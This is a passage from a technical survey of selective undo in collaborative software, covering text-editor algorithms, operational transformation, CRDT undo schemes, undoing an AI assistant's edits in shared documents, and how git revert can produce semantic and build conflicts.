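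Prakash and Knister doubted that a general method could do better than that. One undo can remove the only obstacle to undoing many earlier operations. The program then has to either mark all of them as undoable or search the list when somebody asks to undo one, and both take time proportional to the length of the list.

### Neighbouring edits in DistEdit

DistEdit's first rule, that edits to neighbouring characters conflict, met all the requirements. It allowed only correct undos, but it blocked too many. Prakash and Knister tried twice to relax the rule before they found a version that worked.

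Both attempts failed on the same small example. A user deletes b from abcd and then deletes c, which leaves ad. The list contains DelChar(2, b) and DelChar(2, c), because the c had moved to position 2 by then. Undoing both deletions, in either order, should restore abcd.

In the first attempt, neighbouring deletions no longer conflicted with each other, but neighbouring insertions and deletions still did. The user undoes the deletion of c, which gives acd and adds InsChar(2, c) to the list. The next undo should restore b. The algorithm moves the deletion of b past the deletion of c, as the new rule allows, then meets a conflict at InsChar(2, c). It could have discarded the deletion of c together with its undo, but it looks for such pairs only when it meets a conflict, and by then it has already passed the deletion of c. The new rule therefore broke plain backward undo, which single-user editors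 had long supported.

Prakash and Knister then removed all the conflicts between neighbouring edits. This meant deciding what happens when a deletion moves past an insertion at the same position. The inserted character could belong before or after the deleted one, and the position alone isn't enough to tell which. They first assumed that the inserted character comes before. Under that assumption, if the user has already restored c, the program puts b at position 3 and produces acbd. The opposite assumption fixes this case, but it produces acbd when the user restores b first and c second.

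Both versions meet the same-document requirement, so a test that only replayed the rewritten history would have passed them. Checking the no-trace requirement reveals the first assumption. The deletion of b starts at position 2, and moving it past the deletion of c and then past the restoration of c should leave it there, but it ends up at 3.

When both letters are missing, their gaps are both at position 2, between a and d, so the position alone doesn't show that b's gap comes first. Prakash and Knister therefore gave each insertion and deletion a locator, a unique marker for its place in the text. Two locators can have the same position, but one always precedes the other. A new deletion's locator goes after any already at its position, and a new insertion's locator goes before them. An operation and its inverse share the same locator.

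In the example, the locator for b precedes the locator for c, so Transpose leaves b at position 2 if c is already restored, and moves c to position 3 if b is already restored. Restoring them in either order gives abcd, and an insertion next to a deletion no longer blocks an undo. The editor can keep an ordered list of locators and update it at every edit, as Emacs does with its text markers, or work out their order from the history when an undo needs it. Prakash and Knister expected working it out to be more efficient in general, but keeping the list would make a pure transpose function possible for text.

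### When the conflict is real

Locators removed most of the conflicts in text, but some remain. For example, if Ann types a sentence and Bob deletes a word from it, moving her insertion past his deletion would mean that he deleted the word before it existed.

The simplest response is to refuse the undo and explain why. The algorithm returns the operation that blocked the request, so an editor can show Ann that Bob's deletion is in the way. DistEdit then moves on to her next older operation, which Prakash and Knister found acceptable because group members mostly worked on different parts of a document. This lets Ann continue undoing, but it doesn't remove the sentence. For people who work closely on the same passage, Prakash and Knister suggest undoing everybody's changes, undoing by region or editing by hand.

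A more powerful response is to offer to undo Ann's operation together with all the operations that block its undo. Some of these may belong to other people, so she would need to see the effect before agreeing. Prakash and Knister suggested that the editor could undo and redo the whole group a few times while highlighting the affected text. They did not build this, and they called the design of such an interface unexplored.

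Undoing a command that consists of many operations may succeed only in part. Indenting a paragraph, for example, may insert dozens of characters, and an undo may be able to remove all but a few of them. DistEdit undoes what it can and leaves the rest, on the assumption that users prefer a partial undo to none, but the slide makers whom Fu and colleagues interviewed wanted all or nothing from an AI tool. DistEdit's choice seems harmless for indentation but is riskier for a renamed variable, since a partial undo leaves two names for the same thing and the program may no longer run.

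### Applying the inverse to the current state

A program can avoid all this work on the history by ignoring what happened in between. In *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994), Berlage proposed applying the undo to the current state if that is meaningful there, and otherwise not offering it. Berlage argued that this is more natural for users, because the result depends only on the command and the current state.

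Myers and Kosbie (1996), in *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects*, adopted the same meaning of undo for Amulet, a toolkit for building graphical programs. If a command turned a shape from blue to yellow, undoing it makes the shape blue, whatever its colour is now. Each command stores the object it changed, the old value and the new one. To undo a colour change, Amulet restores the old colour and saves the one it replaced in a new command, so the user can reverse the undo too. The time this takes doesn't depend on how many commands have run since.

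Amulet lists past commands in a window, each with a name or picture of the object it changed. It greys out commands it can't undo, typically because the object is gone. If a command changed several objects, the user can split it and undo the change to just one, such as restoring one of five shapes deleted together.

The two methods differ most when somebody else has worked on the same thing. The table is for a developer who treats any two operations on the same shape as conflicting, as Prakash and Knister do in their drawing example.

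| Ann wants to undo | Since then, Bob has | Moving Ann's operation to the end | Applying the inverse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting x in a text | Inserted y further to the left | Removes the x at its new position | Removes whatever is now at the old position |
| Turning a blue shape yellow | Turned it red | Refuses while Bob's change stands | Makes it blue, and Bob's red is lost |
| Drawing a shape | Enlarged it | Refuses while Bob's change stands | Deletes the shape and Bob's work on it |
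| Turning a blue shape yellow | Deleted it | Refuses while the deletion stands | Refuses |

In the middle rows, moving Ann's operation protects Bob's work but doesn't do what Ann asks, while the direct inverse does what she asks but overwrites Bob's change without warning. The direct inverse has a clear advantage for one person working alone, since it can overwrite only that person's work. Myers and Kosbie thought it would also be ideal for several users if the program labelled each command with a user's name. Labels would help Ann find her own command, but they wouldn't stop the direct inverse from overwriting Bob's colour.

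Myers and Kosbie left selective undo of text edits for later work, writing that the main problem would be deciding where in the document an old command now applies. Prakash and Knister had already solved that problem, but their approach requires more work from the developer. Amulet needs a few extra methods for each type of command, whereas Transpose needs a rule for every ordered pair of types. Inserting and deleting require four rules, and twenty types of command would require 400, although most of those rules could simply swap the two operations.

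Users may not consistently want either method. In *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), Myers, Lai and colleagues asked nine Photoshop users about a picture in which the artist had drawn a star and then duplicated it. If the artist selectively undid the drawing of the first star, all nine thought the copies should stay. If the artist had recoloured the first star before copying it and then undid the recolouring, all but one expected the copies to change colour too. The direct inverse gives the expected result in the first case, but in the second it changes only the original star. The system could not move the operation in either case if the developer treated copying a star as conflicting with earlier changes to it. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed their preference depended on the situation.

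### Selective undo in code editors

Programmers often want to remove an earlier change and keep later ones, even when nobody else has touched the file. They try something, go on to other parts of the code, and then decide the first attempt was wrong. Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, measured how often this happens by analysing 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people and tracing the history of each piece of code to find when it returned to an earlier state.

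They found 15,095 such returns, about 10.3 an hour. Ordinary undo could not have produced 9.5 percent of them, about one an hour for each programmer, because the programmer had made other changes since and kept them. The figure counts only returns that programmers made, by whatever means, so it leaves out cases where somebody wanted the old code back and gave up. It also does not show how many programmers would have used a selective undo command if they had one.

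Azurite, an extension for the programming environment Eclipse, provides such a command. *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* describes how it shows past edits on a timeline, which the programmer can filter and search. A second view shows the history of one piece of code, and the programmer can drag a marker along the timeline to see the code as it was at each point. These views make it easier to choose what to undo, because a history of small edits is hard to read as a list of commands.

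*Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor* (Yoon and Myers, 2015) describes Azurite. According to Myers and colleagues, Azurite adds the inverse edits to the end of the history, as DistEdit did, and offers several interfaces for resolving conflicts. A programmer can therefore resolve a conflict directly, whereas DistEdit offered only the next older operation. This is easier for one person, who knows why both edits are there, than for Ann, who would have to decide about Bob's edit.

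Myers and colleagues point out that regional undo avoids many conflicts because it always undoes the latest change in the selected text. But the selection may cover only part of a change, such as three lines of a ten-line paste. Reversing the whole paste would alter code outside the selection, so some designs reverse only the part inside it. The tool in *Micro-Versioning Tool to Support Experimentation in Exploratory Programming* combines regional undo with an undo tree and marks places in the code where the programmer could switch to an earlier version.

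## Undo in live collaborative editors: operational transformation and CRDTs

The methods so far work on one document with one history list. In a live collaborative editor, each person's computer usually holds its own copy of the document, because people expect to see their own typing at once and sending it across the network first would delay it (Ferrié, Vidot and Cart, 2004, *Concurrent Undo Operations in Collaborative Environments Using Operational Transformation*). The program applies each edit to the local copy immediately and then sends it to the other copies, which may have changed in the meantime.

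This adds a second requirement for undo. Besides removing the effect of the chosen operation, an undo must leave every copy in the same state, even though the copies applied the operations in different orders. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the other, since all the copies can end up with the same wrong result.

### How the copies stay the same

The difficulty exists even without undo. Ferrié and colleagues give the example of the misspelt word "efect". One user adds the missing "f" while another adds an "s" at the end, as the sixth character. If the first user's computer carries out the second command unchanged, the word becomes "effecst", so the computer has to insert the "s" as the seventh character instead.

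Operational transformation (OT) makes this adjustment by rewriting an operation's parameters so that it has its intended effect in a state that other operations have changed. Its basic tool is the inclusion transformation, IT(a, b). It takes two operations that start from the same state and rewrites a for the state after b. (The Transpose function of the last section instead swaps two operations that follow one another.) For two copies to agree, IT must satisfy

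S·a·IT(b, a) = S·b·IT(a, b)

As a result, a copy that applied a first ends up the same as a copy that applied b first. With three simultaneous operations, a must also come out the same whether the program transforms it against b and then c, or against c and then b.

Sun and Sun (2009), in *Context-Based Operational Transformation in Distributed Collaborative Editing Systems*, show how easily this goes wrong. Two people have copies of the text ABC, and position 2 means "after the second character".

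- O1: Bob inserts x at position 2, so his copy reads ABxC.
- O2: Ann inserts 12 at position 1, so her copy reads A12BC.
- O3: Ann inserts 3 at position 3, so her copy reads A123BC.

When O1 reaches Ann's copy, the program transforms it against O2, moving it to position 4, and then against O3, moving it to position 5. Her text becomes A123BxC, which is the correct result.

On Bob's copy, O2 needs no change and gives A12BxC. O3 was simultaneous with Bob's O1, so the program has to transform it against O1. But Ann counted her position in a text that already contained 12, and Bob counted his in a text that didn't, so the two positions can't be compared directly. The program must first transform O1 against O2, which puts the x at position 4. Ann's position 3 is to the left of that, so O3 stays where it is and Bob's copy also reads A123BxC. The first OT algorithm, dOPT, skipped this step and compared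 Ann's position 3 with Bob's original position 2. It therefore moved O3 right to position 4 and produced A12B3xC.

Sun and Sun therefore give every operation a context, the state in which its parameters make sense. They represent the context as the set of original operations that produced that state. O1 and O2 have the empty set as their context, and O3 has {O2}. The program may transform two operations against each other only if their contexts are equal. If the contexts differ, it first transforms one of the operations until they match.

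### Undoing O2

Both copies now read A123BxC, and Ann wants to undo O2, her insertion of 12. The inverse of O2 deletes the two characters after position 1. That command makes sense directly after O2, so its context is {O2}, the text A12BC. The current text has the context {O1, O2, O3}. The program has to transform the inverse against the difference, O1 and O3:

1. O1 has an empty context, so the program first transforms it against O2. It becomes "insert x at position 4", with the context {O2}.
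2. The program transforms the inverse against this version of O1. The x is to the right of the deletion, so the inverse doesn't change. Its context is now {O1, O2}.
3. O3 has the context {O2}, so the program transforms it against the same version of O1. It remains "insert 3 at position 3", now with the context {O1, O2}.
4. The program transforms the inverse against O3. The 3 comes directly after the deleted characters, so again nothing changes, and the context is {O1, O2, O3}.
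5. The context matches the current text, so the program carries out the deletion. The result is A3BxC.

The positions happened not to move in this example. If Bob had inserted his x at the start, the unadjusted inverse would have deleted A1 instead of 12.

OT systems before Sun and Sun's used causal order to decide which operations to transform against each other. One operation comes causally before another if the user who made the second had already received the first. The program transforms two operations against each other when neither comes before the other. This order covers only operations that users generate, so it doesn't include the inverse of O2, which the software generates. Giving the inverse the place of Ann's undo command doesn't solve the problem, because O1 and O3 had reached her copy before she pressed undo. The inverse would then come causally after both, and the program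 would transform it against neither.

Contexts also handle edits made concurrently with an undo. Suppose Bob adds an exclamation mark at the end of A123BxC, at position 7, before he receives Ann's undo. Her copy is already down to five characters. Bob's operation has O1, O2 and O3 in its context but not the inverse of O2, so Ann's program transforms it against the inverse and inserts the mark at position 5. Both copies read A3BxC! once Bob receives the undo.

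The undo is correct by Sun and Sun's definition because it removes the effect of O2 and keeps the effects of the other operations. But Ann typed the 3 to continue 1 and 2, and the 3 now stands alone in the middle of the text.

Yu, André and Ignat, in *A CRDT Supporting Selective Undo for Collaborative Text Editing*, call such leftovers groundless. In their example, somebody inserts "not " into "this is hard", and undoing the insertion of "this is hard" then leaves only "not ". Their editor treats text that a user inserted inside another string as built on that string, warns the user before an undo that would strand it, and lets the user decide what stays. If one user undoes the sentence before "not " has arrived from another copy, the editor can't warn them. All the copies then have to remove "not " without asking anybody, so that they stay the same. The rule would not catch Ann's 3, because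 she typed it at the end of 12, not inside it.

### What undo demands of the transformation

A transformation that keeps ordinary edits in step can still fail once people undo things. Sun and Sun list two properties that matter here, which earlier work on undo in group editors had identified. With X⁻¹ as the inverse of X, the first (inverse property 2) is

IT(IT(O, X), X⁻¹) = O

This is the no-trace requirement from the last section, restated for IT. The other (inverse property 3) says that the order of inverting and transforming must not matter. With b′ = IT(b, a),

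IT(a⁻¹, b′) = (IT(a, b))⁻¹

Ferrié and colleagues state corresponding conditions for whole sequences of operations. Their condition C3 requires that an operation and its undo together have no effect on how the program transforms any other operation, even if other operations came between them. C4 requires the command that undoes an operation to be the same on every copy, whichever order that copy applied the operations in.

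They show what happens without C3 in a text consisting of the single letter b. Ann deletes the b and then undoes the deletion. Bob, who has received neither change, inserts an a after the b. When his insertion reaches Ann's copy, the program first transforms it against her deletion, which places the a at the start of an empty text. It then transforms the insertion against the return of the b. Both letters now have the same position, and the program breaks the tie alphabetically. Both copies end up reading ab instead of ba, even though Bob put the a after the b and Ann's undo should have cancelled her deletion.

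C4 fails in much the same way if Bob's a arrives before Ann presses undo. Both copies then read a. If the program inverts her original deletion and transforms the result against Bob's insertion, the tie rule again produces ab. If it inverts the deletion in the form that ran on Bob's copy, where the text was ba, the result is ba. Once the b is gone, the position of the a no longer shows which side of it the b was on. Prakash and Knister met the same difficulty with neighbouring deletions and solved it with locators.

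Their own method moves the operation to the end of the list before inverting it. It therefore meets C4 automatically, as Ferrié and colleagues point out, and only has to ensure a condition equivalent to C3.

Sun and Sun found it fairly easy to write transformation rules that meet the condition for two operations, but the other three conditions are hard to meet and to verify, and published rules have violated them. Sun and Sun's algorithm avoids situations where those three matter. When an operation would have to pass both X and its undo, the algorithm skips the pair. To undo an operation, it first transforms the original against the simultaneous edits and then inverts it. It also transforms operations in one agreed order, which a central server can supply without extra work. Sun and Sun consider a central server adequate for live sessions, which typically have fewer than ten users.

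Ferrié and colleagues make undo a separate type of operation. The program transforms "undo this deletion" past the later operations and works out the actual inverse only just before executing it. The rules for this are generic, so the developer of a new application doesn't have to write any. In some cases, though, the program has to reorder the history to find the answer.

Correct transformation can also take a lot of computation. If ten people edit the same state at once, the last edit to arrive needs at least nine transformations. A program that keeps only the original form of each operation would perform 511, because it has to rebuild every intermediate version. The number roughly doubles with each further edit. Sun and Sun avoid this by storing the transformed versions as well.

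### Undo without a central server

A peer-to-peer editor has no server to order operations, and some copies may be offline for hours, so nobody can remove an operation from every copy's history. An undo therefore has to be a new operation that spreads like any other edit. In *An Undo Framework for P2P Collaborative Editing*, Weiss, Urso and Molli (2012) built an OT framework on this idea called UNO, short for "Undo as a New Operation", which lets any user undo any change. They argue that peer-to-peer editors need this because users are not aware of each other's changes and may find duplicate work, conflicting edits or malicious content when their copies are merged.

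If an editor sends undos as operations, two people can undo the same operation at the same time. Sun and Sun let each undo reverse the one before it, so an operation counts as undone if people have undone it an odd number of times. They compare this to a lamp with several switches. If two people press at once and the lamp ends up in the wrong state, either can press again.

Yu, Elvinger and Ignat (2019), in *A Generic Undo Support for State-Based CRDTs*, give an example in which counting undos and redos gives the wrong result. Ann adds an element to a set, undoes the addition and then redoes it. Bob receives the addition and undoes it before he receives Ann's undo and redo. Once they arrive, his copy has two undos and one redo, three in all, so by Sun and Sun's rule the element is gone. Yu and colleagues say it should be there, because the two undos were the same step taken twice and Ann's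 redo came after it.

They solve this by storing one number for each operation, called its undo length. The number starts at 0, and each undo or redo adds 1 to it on the copy where it happens. An odd number means the operation is undone. When two copies merge, they keep the larger number. Ann's copy has 2 and Bob's has 1, so both end with 2, and the element stays.

| Rule | Ann and Bob both undo the operation at once | Ann undoes and redoes it while Bob undoes it |
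|---|---|---|
| An odd number of undos and redos means undone (Sun and Sun) | Operation stands | Operation undone |
| Compare the number of undos with the number of redos (*Logoot-Undo*) | Operation undone | Operation undone |
| Keep the larger undo length (Yu and colleagues) | Operation undone | Operation stands |

The middle row is from a peer-to-peer text editor by Weiss, Urso and Molli, as Yu and colleagues describe it.

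Taking the larger number seems clearly right in the first column but more debatable in the second. Ann may have pressed undo and redo only to look at an earlier version, while Bob undid the addition because he wanted it gone. Her redo overrides his undo, even though she had not seen it. The undo length favors whoever has pressed undo and redo more times, whereas the lamp at least treats their wishes equally.

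### Undo in a CRDT

Yu and colleagues designed the undo length for conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). A CRDT is a data structure whose copies reach the same state regardless of the order in which simultaneous updates arrive, so the program doesn't need to transform positions. In a state-based CRDT, copies send each other their state and merge what they receive with their own. The result must not depend on the order of the merges or on how many times a copy receives the same state.

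The drawback is that information can only grow. Take a shared set whose copies merge by combining their elements. If Ann removes an element and then merges with Bob's copy, which still has it, the element returns. A common solution is to keep the element but flag it as removed, and to preserve the flag in every merge. That makes removal work, but afterwards nobody can add the element back, so a designer who uses removal to undo an addition can't offer a redo. More elaborate CRDTs solve this by recording which additions were in a user's copy when that user removed the element, but the designer has to write a new data type for each case, and the extra records can add substantial overhead.

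Undo lengths let an existing CRDT support undo without inverse operations. The program stores a number, the undo length, for each operation beside the data and never removes anything. To display the document, it leaves out the operations with odd lengths and merges the rest. An undo changes one number, and copies of the document merge these numbers separately from the data.

In a text editor, a character appears if its insertion stands and every deletion of it is currently undone, meaning the deletion's undo length is odd. If Ann and Bob both delete the same character and Ann undoes her deletion, the character stays hidden because Bob's deletion still stands, which is the as-if-never result. Yu and colleagues note that a designer could instead treat both deletions as one operation, in which case Ann's undo would bring the character back against Bob's wish.

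The method fits some data types better than others. The example counter records how many additions each person has made, and each number depends on the one before it. Under the method's definitions, undoing the second of Ann's three additions also invalidates the third. The counter then shows 1, but it would show 2 if the second addition had never happened. The method also leaves out operations with several parts, which would include a find-and-replace across a document.

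### Restoring an earlier value of a field

An undo length shows whether one operation is in effect, which is not enough for the local undo of most office and design programs, as Stewen and Kleppmann point out. In their earlier example, Ann turns a black rectangle red, Bob turns it green, and Ann's undo makes it black. With undo lengths, her undo would have to hide Bob's operation as well as her own. If Bob then presses undo, the rectangle should return to red, its colour before his last change, so his undo would have to redo Ann's operation.

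Their own algorithm is for a register, a CRDT that holds the value of one field, such as a colour. If several people set the field at the same moment, the register keeps all their values. An undo adds an operation that contains no value, only a pointer to the user's last change, and restores the state just before that change. Ann's undo points to her red, so the register returns to black, the colour before red. If she presses redo, the new operation points to her undo. The state just before the undo was green, so her redo brings back Bob's colour and not her own. Each user's undo and redo lists hold only that user's operations.

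The copies agree because each one computes the value from the same history by the same steps, but the result can still be strange. In one of the paper's examples, a field holds 2. User A sets it to 4 while user B sets it to 3, and B then replaces both values with 5. Both users then press undo at the same time. The value before A's last change was 2, and before B's last change the field held both 3 and 4. After the copies exchange their undos, the field holds 2, 3 and 4, and the application has to choose one or show them all.

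Bob's undo in the rectangle example is also questionable, because it gives him red, which Ann had already decided against and Bob never chose. Stewen and Kleppmann regard this as the correct outcome of local undo. It follows from the rule, but it is hard to think of a user who would want it.

Another reason they reject global undo for CRDTs is that operations have no final order, because a delayed edit can arrive at any time. If someone undoes everything from the last five minutes, and an edit made three minutes ago then arrives from a laptop that was offline, it is unclear whether the undo should cover that edit.

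Their implementation has about 350 lines of code and passed 30 tests, including cases with several users. In 2024 it was a standalone prototype, which they intended to add to the CRDT library Automerge.

Edwards and Petricek (2025) made the opposite choice about later values in Baseline, a platform for structured data such as lists and tables. Each Baseline document has a history that only grows. People can copy a document together with its history, edit the copies separately and later transfer individual changes between them. Baseline records changes to the structure of the data in the same way as changes to its content.

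To undo an earlier operation, Baseline computes its inverse in the state directly after it, then transforms all the later operations past this inverse. This produces the history as it would have been without the operation, which Baseline discards, and a change that turns the current document into the end state of that history. Baseline applies this change, and users can share it like any other.

When a later operation and the inverse write to the same place, the later operation takes precedence. In the earlier priority example, the field would stay at 5, the value it would have if the undone operation had never happened, whereas Stewen and Kleppmann's register would go back to 3.

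Baseline records changes of structure, so it can undo across them. Suppose Ann reassigns a task from Jack to Jill, and Bob then turns the field into a list so that a task can have several people. Under Baseline's rules, undoing Ann's change would replace Jill with Jack in the list. Undoing Bob's change is harder if somebody has since added Tom, because a single field can't hold both names. When an operation can't be moved back before an earlier one, Edwards and Petricek take this as a sign that it depends on the earlier one.

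They acknowledge that there is "no objective answer" to whether a transformed operation still does the same thing, so they treat the rules as axioms and check that these match intuition. They also test that an operation sent to another copy and back returns unchanged. Their implementation of the rules is incomplete because the number of rules grew with each new type of operation.

### What products and libraries do

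For their survey of products, Stewen and Kleppmann changed the colour of a rectangle in the design programs and the value of a cell in the spreadsheets. In the five products with local undo, redo restored the state just before the undo, even if that brought back another user's value.

This matches Figma's rule that undoing and then redoing the same number of times must leave the document as it was. Figma's developers call undo with several users "inherently confusing" and settled on the rule after a lot of trouble. They had in mind people who undo many steps, copy something from the old version and redo to the present. If redo only restored the user's own changes, as in a single-user program, it could overwrite someone else's later edits.

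Developers who build a collaborative program often take undo from a library. Liveblocks, which sells tools for such programs, recommends a separate undo history for each user instead of saved states. SpreadJS, a spreadsheet component from MESCIUS, also keeps separate histories and transforms the undo where necessary. If Alice changes a cell in row 1 and Bob inserts a row above it, her undo applies to row 2, where the cell now is. The library Loro also restores the cursor. If a user selects "hello" in "hello world" and deletes it with the space after it, undo restores both the text and the selection.

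By default, undo in the CRDT library Yjs covers all users' changes, but a developer can limit it to changes from chosen sources, called origins. In Stewen and Kleppmann's tests, undo in that mode stopped working once a change from any other origin arrived, so it did not provide local undo. Yjs also keeps only the latest of several simultaneous values, and undo can't restore the others.

*Undo/Redo*, a page in the documentation of Collabs, another CRDT library, says that the library has no built-in undo and advises developers on how to add one. To undo an insertion, for instance, the program should delete the character by its permanent identifier, because its position in the text may have changed. The page describes such undos as approximate, since the result may differ from a document in which the operation never happened. Collabs' developers don't plan to support undo of other people's operations,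 selective undo or exact undo.

None of these products or libraries lets a person pick a change to undo from a list of everybody's changes. The closest is a research editor called Wyde, an extension of Emacs that builds on the CRDT for text with the groundless strings. *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* (Yu, 2016) describes how Wyde keeps a document's complete history, even between sessions, and shows it beside the text. The user can narrow the history to one region, one author or operations whose text matches a pattern, and then undo or redo the selected operation with a single key. Pressing the key again continues with the same author's next older operation. Yu designed these defaults to make undo at least as convenient as in an ordinary editor, but the account of how well they work is based on Yu's own use.

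### Undoing an AI assistant's edits

Stewen and Kleppmann's survey covers edits by people, and the libraries describe undo in terms of users and their devices. An AI assistant in a shared document doesn't fit this scheme well, because it makes changes but doesn't normally use undo. What a person can undo then depends mainly on how the editor records the assistant's changes.

If the editor records the assistant's changes as made by the person who requested them, that person can undo them with the undo key. The changes then share one undo list with the person's own typing, so someone who keeps writing elsewhere while the assistant revises a section would have to undo the new writing first. In the products with local undo, undoing the assistant's changes would also overwrite whatever a colleague had since put in the same field.

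If the editor records the assistant as a separate user, nobody can reverse its changes with local undo. People then need selective undo by author, as in Wyde, where they could list the assistant's operations and pick one to undo. With Yjs, a developer could offer a separate undo for the assistant's origin. Judging by Stewen and Kleppmann's tests, that undo would stop working once a colleague made a change, which in a busy document may be seconds later.

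The problem of Ann's 3 also occurs in text, on a larger scale. Suppose the assistant writes a paragraph and a colleague corrects a figure in it and adds half a sentence. With Sun and Sun's method, undoing the assistant's insertion removes the assistant's words and leaves the colleague's figure and half-sentence on their own. The editor by Yu, André and Ignat would treat the colleague's additions as built on the paragraph and hide them too, unless the person undoing it chose to keep them. Either way, the colleague's work no longer means what it did, and the colleague may not be there when somebody undoes the insertion.

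## Reverting one commit in a shared repository

Most programmers share code through git, in larger units than people exchange when typing in a live document. A git commit records the contents of all the project's files at one moment, with an author, a message and a pointer to its parent, the commit before it. A branch is a name for one line of work. It points to the latest commit on that line and moves forward with each new commit. People usually work on their own branches and merge them into a shared main branch, often through a pull request, a proposal to merge that others can review first.

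Git offers two ways to remove a bad commit from the main branch, and one of them, the reset command, can also discard other people's work. Reset is a form of snapshot restore that moves the branch back to an earlier commit and drops every later one, as Git-Mastery's *Rewriting History to Start Over* explains. If Ann resets the shared branch to the commit before hers, Bob's later commits disappear from it. Beej's Guide to Git therefore recommends talking to the team before rewriting a public branch. Even then, Bob's next merge can bring the bad commit back, because his own copy still contains it.

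According to Git's manual, the revert command records a new commit that reverses the effect of the old one, much as history undo adds an inverse to the end of the list. It does not change the existing history.

### What git revert computes

Git creates that new commit with a three-way merge, the same procedure it uses to join two branches. The merge compares two versions of the files with a third version, the base, from which both started. Where only one version differs from the base, git takes that version. Where both contain the same change, git takes that change. Where their changes differ, git reports a merge conflict.

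In an ordinary merge, the base is the last commit that the two branches have in common. A revert uses an unusual base, which Asthana (2026), in *replay*, a proposed addition to git for reverting commits on a server, writes out in one line. With C as the unwanted commit, it amounts to

revert(C) = merge(base: C, one side: the current state, other side: the parent of C)

To revert a commit C, git starts from the files as they were at C and applies both the changes people have made since and the reverse of C. This keeps the later work and removes the unwanted change. If a later commit has changed the same lines as C, git marks the conflicting lines in the file and leaves the user to resolve them or cancel the revert.

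Git compares only three versions, so the number of commits between C and the present doesn't affect the revert. The revert is also unaffected if somebody changed one of C's lines and somebody else changed it back, because the line is then the same as in the base. To handle that case, Prakash and Knister had to search the history for undone pairs.

Git revert can't follow code that has moved to another file. Suppose Ann's commit added a function to one file, Bob moved the function to another, and Ann then reverts her commit. The first file lacked the function before Ann's commit and lacks it now, so the function stays out. Git keeps the function in the second file because Ann's commit didn't add it there. The function survives the revert, and git reports no conflict.

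When someone reverts several commits, Git starts with the newest because, according to Asthana, taking changes off the top reduces conflicts. This order still leaves some avoidable conflicts. Suppose Ann changed a setting from 1 to 2 in one commit and from 2 to 3 in the next, and Bob then set it back to 1 by hand. Reverting Ann's second commit produces a conflict, because the base has 3, the current state has 1 and that commit's parent has 2. Reverting both commits in a single merge produces no conflict, because the current state and the state before Ann's first commit both have 1. Asthana's documentation recommends a single merge for undoing a whole merge request.

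### A clean revert that breaks the program

In this example, Ann's commit A adds a helper function to an existing file, and Bob's commit B adds a new file that calls it. The code is in Go, and amounts are in cents.

```go
// price.go: commit A, by Ann
func withTax(cents int) int {
    return cents * 120 / 100
}

// invoice.go: commit B, by Bob
func invoiceTotal(cents int) int {
    return withTax(cents) + 500 // shipping
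}
```

Ann then reverts commit A. Git compares the three versions as follows.

| | Base (commit A) | Current state | Parent of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| withTax in price.go | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| invoice.go | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |

In each row only one side differs from the base, so git reports no conflict. The revert succeeds, but the next build fails because invoice.go calls a function that doesn't exist.

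This is a semantic conflict, in which changes merge as text but clash in meaning. As with the line telling the printer to expect the files on 8 May, the undo keeps what Bob wrote, even though he would have put the calculation in his own function if withTax had not existed. In this case, though, a compiler reports the problem.

Failures like this also occur in ordinary merges. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (Towqir, He and colleagues, 2025) calls them build conflicts and cites earlier findings that many arise when one branch changes or removes a definition while the other adds a new use of it. A revert causes the same conflict when it removes a definition that someone has since started to use.

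BuCoR is a tool that tries to repair build conflicts in which one branch changes a definition and the other adds a new use of it. It copies the edit that the first branch made to its own uses and applies it to the new one. It also has 16 fixed rules for common cases. On 88 real build conflicts from 30 open-source projects, it suggested at least one solution for 65 and resolved 34 correctly.

Towqir and colleagues tested ordinary merges, but the idea could work for reverts. If Ann's commit had also replaced the tax calculation with a call to withTax in three other places, reverting it would put the calculation back there. A tool could then make the same edit in Bob's function, and the result would be close to what Bob would have written. If her commit only added withTax, there is no such edit to copy.

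Code that depends on the reverted commit may also arrive after the revert. Suppose Carol started a branch while withTax was on the main branch, and her new code calls it. Her branch still builds after Ann's revert because it has its own copy of the function. When Carol merges, Git compares both branches with their common ancestor, which contains withTax. The main branch has removed the function and her branch hasn't changed it, so Git deletes it and Carol's call fails. A successful build right after the revert shows only that nothing on the main branch needed the function at that point.

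### What tests catch and miss

In some languages, a missing function causes no error until the program tries to call it. *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents that write code in parallel, gives an example in Python. One task adds functions that call a set of helpers, and the other renames the helpers. Git merges the two changes cleanly, but the first call to a new function fails because Python looks for the helper only when it reaches the call. The paper found that if the first agent gets a message about the rename, it uses the new name and the combined code passes. A message about a revert would be less useful, since it could only tell Bob that his code needs rewriting.

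In the worst cases, a revert causes no error but makes the program give wrong results. Suppose the program had a function that returned the price of an item, and Ann's commit changed it to include tax. Bob then wrote an invoice function that adds only shipping to that price. After Ann reverts her commit, the program still builds and runs, but the invoice leaves out tax, so the total for an item costing 1,000 cents is 1,500 cents instead of 1,700.

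A test detects this only if it runs the affected code and checks the amount. If Bob wrote a test that expects 1,700, it would fail after the revert. But unit tests often replace other functions with stand-ins that return fixed values, and if Bob's test used one for the price function, it would still pass.

Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, tried to generate the missing tests automatically. They use "semantic conflict" only for changes in behaviour, not for failed builds. In their example, from a real project, a method for cleaning up text made two calls to remove extra spaces. Two developers each noticed the redundancy and deleted a different call. The merged program compiled but no longer removed extra spaces.

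The tool SAM generates tests and runs them on the base, both sides and the merged program. If a test passes on the first three but fails on the merged program, SAM reports a conflict. With the best combination of test generators, it found 9 of 28 conflicts and raised few false alarms. A warning from such a tool is therefore worth reading, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the merge has no conflicts.

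SAM would have generated no tests for Ann's and Bob's commits, because it does so only when both sides have changed the same method, constructor or field. Its rule also doesn't carry over well to reverts. No test of Bob's invoice can pass on commit A or on its parent, because invoice.go did not exist yet. It makes more sense to run all the tests just before and just after a revert. Some will fail for good reason, such as tests that somebody added later for the feature Ann has removed, so a person has to sort the failures.

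### Reverting a merge

Merging two branches in git usually creates a merge commit, which has two parents. To revert it, the user has to tell git which parent to treat as the main line. The resulting commit looks like any other revert, but it causes problems if the team later wants the branch's changes.

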